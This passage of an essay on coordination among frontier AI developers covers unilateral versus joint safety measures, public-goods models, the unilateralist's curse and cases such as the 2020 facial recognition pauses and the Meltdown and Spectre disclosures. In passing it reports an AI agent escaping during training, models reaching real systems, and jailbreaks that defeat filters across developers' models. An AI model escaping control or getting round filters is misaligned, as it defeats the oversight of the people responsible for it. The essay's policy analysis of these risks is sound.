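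A legal requirement would cover developers that would never sign a contract, but it would apply only to developers that the country passing it can regulate, and legislators would have to keep the tests up to date. Felstead considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's agreement, but it would need the rival's consent to assist, so that part of the commitment requires joint action. The charter doesn't define which projects qualify, so OpenAI could decide that none does.

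### What developers do better separately

A developer can act immediately on its own. When an OpenAI agent escaped during training in September 2026, OpenAI could stop the run without asking anyone. Joint rules take longer, and the delay matters more as progress speeds up. Felstead notes METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If developers took six months to negotiate a rule, it would apply to models that could complete tasks nearly three times as long as models could when the talks began.

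Joint rules can also be only as strict as the most reluctant participant will accept, as in the White House accord. OpenAI cancelled a finished model on its own the day before company leaders signed that accord. Acting alone also carries far less antitrust risk.

Developers that decide separately can try different methods. Suppose three developers each test a different way of detecting deception in models, and each method has a 30% chance of working. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one works. If the developers all agreed to work on one method, the chance might stay at 30%.

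Variety in filters is less useful when attackers can choose among the developers' models, because they need to defeat only one filter. If every developer used the same filter, attackers would have fewer chances to find a weak one, but a single successful jailbreak would work on every model. Developers could reduce both risks by agreeing on how much protection a filter must provide and letting each company decide how to provide it.

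### What requires joint action

Some precautions cost more than any one company is willing to bear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July, roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A developer that stopped building for a year would risk its share of that value while its competitors continued.

Felstead argues that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish little. Anthropic made a similar point in June, that such a pause would change which company was in front without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is probably true of a pause meant to give governments time to write rules, but it is less true of one meant to reduce the danger from the company's own models. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves more than a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

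Joint action is also necessary when the information needed to fix a problem would help attackers. B cannot safely publish a jailbreak that works on every developer's models, so it has to tell C privately, and they have to agree on when to tell everyone else.

Scientists have occasionally managed a joint pause without a law. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) cites the moratorium as a successful group decision. But it lasted only about seven months, and few of the scientists, unlike an AI developer, would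 have lost paying customers by waiting.

Separate plans can also interfere with one another in an emergency. Suppose hackers use stolen accounts at both B and C. B plans to close suspicious accounts immediately, while C plans to leave them open and trace the hackers. By closing its accounts, B may alert the hackers, who then abandon the accounts C is watching. Both plans are reasonable, and neither company would discover the conflict by testing its own plan.

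Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers pay too little attention to this problem in their policies. The policies specify when each company will strengthen its own safeguards, but the companies would have to improvise most of their joint response during a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

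The registry would let companies keep much of the independence they have when acting separately, because each would write its own plan. Mengesha thinks that transparency alone might improve coordination substantially, though the proposal also includes bonds that companies would forfeit if they broke their promises. Companies might still resist, since a vague plan leaves them more freedom to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. They could also file plans that look precise but depend on thresholds they expect never to reach.

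### Sorting problems by how efforts combine

A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Protection from a dangerous AI model is largely a public good, so companies have an incentive to let others provide it. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021), which summarises a paper De Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, notes that the difficulty of providing a public good depends partly on whether one actor's effort is enough or many must contribute.

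Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual efforts can produce a public good. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the efforts of three companies and *X* the protection that everyone receives. In the usual case, efforts add up:

*X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃

Under a best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts:

*X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)

Under a weakest-link rule, only the smallest does:

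*X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)

Suppose B, C and D can each spend $10 million on a precaution. If all three spend, the result is worth $15 million to each under every rule. The rules differ in what happens when only some spend.

| Rule | Value to each company if one spends | If two spend | If all three spend | What each company prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million | To spend only if nobody else will |
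| Efforts add up | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million | Never to spend |
| Weakest link | $0 | $0 | $15 million | To spend only if both others do |

When efforts add up, each company would have to pay $10 million for a step worth only $5 million to it, so none acts. All would be better off if all acted, but each would gain by breaking an agreement, so this case most needs enforcement. Under the weakest-link rule, a company that expects the others to spend gains $5 million by joining them, and once all three have started, none has a reason to stop. They may need only a credible announcement or a shared timetable.

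Hirshleifer found that companies or people undersupply weakest-link goods less than usual and best-shot goods more than usual. He used the weakest-link rule to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the prediction about undersupply in laboratory experiments.

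The best-shot rule does worst, even though one company's effort is enough, because that company considers only its own benefit. If the precaution cost $20 million, no company would buy it alone for a benefit of $15 million, so the three would have to share the cost to get the combined benefit of $45 million.

The economist Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, applied the same three rules to countries. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives polio vaccines as an example of a best-shot good. Protecting its own people gave the United States enough reason to develop them, and other countries then used them too. Particle physics laboratories are also best-shot goods, but they cost so much that countries pay for them jointly.

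In AI, a method for detecting deception or repairing flawed software comes closest to a best-shot good. Anthropic helped software makers find more than 10,000 serious flaws without needing OpenAI's consent, and anyone who uses the repaired software benefits. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) includes in this class breakthroughs in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as intended. But the paper warns that safety research often also improves a model's capabilities. A developer may therefore hesitate to share a discovery that could help its rivals catch up.

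Accidents and loss of control are problems where efforts add up, as long as each developer's models create a separate danger. If B makes its agents less likely to escape, it reduces the total risk even if C does nothing. Barrett's examples of such problems are ozone-depleting gases and greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol on ozone succeeded largely because it restricted trade with countries that refused to join, and its members later compensated developing countries for the cost of complying. The Kyoto Protocol on climate had no comparable enforcement.

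Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, thinks treaty design only partly explains why countries cooperated more successfully on ozone than on climate change. Industry had fairly cheap substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, while replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive. If the same is true of AI, developers will find it easier to agree on better monitoring than on slower training, however well they write the agreement.

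Barrett's main example of a weakest-link good is disease eradication, because an outbreak anywhere can spread again. The smallpox programme cost about $100 million and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet it came close to failing. The equivalent for AI is keeping a dangerous ability away from attackers who can choose any model. If A offers that ability without safeguards, B's filters protect few people, although some attackers will stay with B's model.

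The encouraging prediction about weakest-link goods assumes that every company values the result enough to pay its share. Suppose the precaution is worth only $5 million to D. D will refuse to spend $10 million on it, and B and C's spending will achieve nothing. The precaution would still be worth $35 million to the three companies together and cost them $30 million, so B and C could afford to pay D to join. They could also give D a working filter for free, which would look less like a payment between competitors and might cost them very little.

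A single release can involve all three rules. After developer A launches its hacking model, B can act alone to help repair vulnerable software, each company can reduce accidents with its own agents, and attackers will look for the least protected model. Blomquist and colleagues recommend matching the solution to the problem, because seeking an international agreement wastes time when individual companies could act, as does pressuring individual companies when the problem needs an agreement.

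The rule can also change after a release. Before anyone has published the weights of a model with a new hacking ability, every developer must hold back to keep that ability out of circulation. Once D publishes them, B and C can't undo the release by holding back, and the most useful remaining work may be repairs that one company can begin immediately. Developers therefore have the most to gain from an agreement before the first open release.

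### When one developer in five is wrong

The need for everyone's restraint creates a problem even among developers who all want to be careful. Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous ability. Each judges independently whether releasing its model would be safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it would. The chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is

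1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The problem grows with the size of the group, and with ten developers the chance that at least one errs would be 65%. It arises even without greed or bias, since everyone in their model wants what is best for all. If commercial pressure raised each developer's chance of error to 20%, the chance that at least one of five errs would be 67%.

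The unilateralist's curse is most serious when nobody can reverse the action. Bostrom and colleagues mention a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one person to do it. Releasing open weights is similar, because one developer can do it alone and nobody can reverse it.

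A shared judgement would reduce the chance that any developer errs, but all the developers would share any error it contained. If all five rely on one test that has a 10% chance of missing the danger, there is a 10% chance that they all miss it.

| How developers decide | Chance of at least one dangerous release | Chance that all five release | Average number of dangerous releases |
|---|---|---|---|
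| Five independent judgements, each developer acting on its own | 41% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| One shared test | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Five independent judgements, then a binding majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.04 |

The average number of dangerous releases is the same whether developers decide separately or share a test. If a single release is enough to do nearly all the damage, as when an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, the shared test is much safer. If every release adds the same amount of harm, the two approaches are equally safe. If society could cope with one dangerous model but not five, deciding separately is safer.

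The majority vote does best because the developers judge the risk separately but decide together. The vote would go wrong only if at least three of the five made the same mistake, which is unlikely if their errors are independent. But all five would have to accept the result, and agreeing to withhold a model because of a vote would carry the same antitrust risk as any other agreed delay. Developers could get part of the benefit by publishing their assessments before they decide, so that an optimistic company learns that the other four disagree.

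Real developers probably make correlated errors, because they use similar tests and sometimes the same contractor. Anthropic and Meta used the same contractor when similar configuration errors let their models reach real systems. But a shared contractor can also spread corrections.

Developers can also reduce the curse without communicating, if each becomes more cautious because it knows others face the same choice. To bring the risk for the group of five down to 10%, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2%. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, an action's true value varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in each agent's estimate have the same standard deviation. Each agent should act only if its own estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so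 cursed* argues that people are mistaken to treat the curse as a flaw that affects all agents.

Under this solution, a company would have to hold back a product that its own evidence suggests is safe, merely because it might be the most optimistic of several developers. This would be hard to do, since a company that profits from releasing would find reasons to trust its own evidence.

The strongest objection is that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, and also that it is not clear their principle would have improved past decisions. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember, and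 that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

The objection is stronger against conformity in general than against caution about releases. A developer that wrongly issues a warning or pauses its own training bears much of the harm itself and can correct the mistake, whereas wrongly publishing a dangerous model's weights harms everyone and can't be undone. Developers can therefore each decide alone to warn or hold back, and decide jointly only on releases that they cannot recall.

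By the same arithmetic, requiring unanimity can also lead to mistakes. If any of five developers can block a beneficial joint pause, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A pause that needed every frontier developer's consent would have the same weakness, even if all of them were sincere.

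### Facial recognition in June 2020

In June 2020, three large companies limited their facial recognition businesses within four days. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later, Amazon began a one-year ban on police use of its Rekognition software. On 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law based on human rights.

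The three companies chose different terms and announced them separately, far sooner than they could have negotiated a common rule. All three were responding to the protests against police violence that spread after a Minneapolis officer killed George Floyd on 25 May. Researchers had also shown that several commercial systems made far more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. As with the slowdowns of 2026, outsiders cannot tell how much each company copied the others and how much it responded to events.

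At least two of the companies gave up little by adopting the restrictions. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments at the time, and IBM was a minor supplier. Amazon gave up more, but it set its restriction at one year, so it could return if the market proved valuable.

Amazon extended its moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software indefinitely in May 2021. Microsoft kept its ban, and in 2024 it also barred American police from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's promise was narrower than many people had assumed. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric system for the British government that included facial matching. IBM denied that this broke its promise, which had covered only "general purpose" software.

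Police could still buy facial recognition elsewhere. Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, publicly declined to follow the larger companies. Its chief executive said in 2023 that American police had used the system for nearly a million searches. Congress had still not passed the law that Microsoft wanted.

The weakest-link rule predicts this, because a police department needs only one willing supplier. The three companies' restraint kept their own products out of police investigations, which is a benefit if those products would have caused wrongful arrests, but police could still get the technology from other suppliers. A pause by the leading AI developers would have the same limit if customers could turn to a developer like D.

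### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18

The response to two flaws in computer chips shows what rivals can do jointly when each needs the others' help. On 1 June 2017, a researcher at Google told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about the first of these flaws. The flaws, named Meltdown and Spectre, could let a malicious program read passwords and other secrets that the processor should have kept from it. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, while Spectre affected nearly every modern processor.

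No company could protect its customers from the processor flaws on its own. Chip makers had to change the low-level code that controls their processors, and Microsoft, Apple and the developers of Linux had to change their operating systems. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google then had to install the changes on their machines. If any company had announced the flaws early, it would have exposed every company's customers. The companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018, when they planned to publish the fixes together.

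The companies kept the flaws secret for about seven months, even though they competed in chips, software and cloud services. Intel later told Congress it had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws. By the time they became public, the largest cloud companies had already protected much of their equipment.

The secret got out through the work on the repairs. Linux developers work in public, and observers noticed that they were rushing through an unusually large change without fully explaining it. In late December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change, and his explanation hinted at how the attack worked. The technology site The Register reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies announced it the next day, six days early.

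Companies outside the group suffered most from the early announcement. Many smaller cloud providers and some operating system projects learned of the flaws from the news and had to organise their own response. Intel had not told the US government's cybersecurity agency either. Secrecy may also have limited testing. On 22 January, Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

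Including more companies would have protected more users but also made a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 2% chance of revealing the secret, the formula used for the unilateralist's curse gives an 18% chance of a leak with ten organisations and 64% with fifty. A sensible compromise would be to tell a small group first, so it can prepare the repair, and the others shortly before publication.

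AI developers could handle a jailbreak that works on all their models in much the same way. The Frontier Model Forum already gives its members a private channel for such warnings, though xAI and the Chinese developers would be left out, as the smaller cloud companies were. Jointly delaying a dangerous new model would be harder. A developer that breaks the delay can start selling its model while the others wait, whereas none of the companies in 2017 could win customers by revealing the flaws early. The chip companies also knew what they had to repair and set a date for finishing. Developers who paused because a model had become too capable might not know what would make it safe or how long the pause would have to last.
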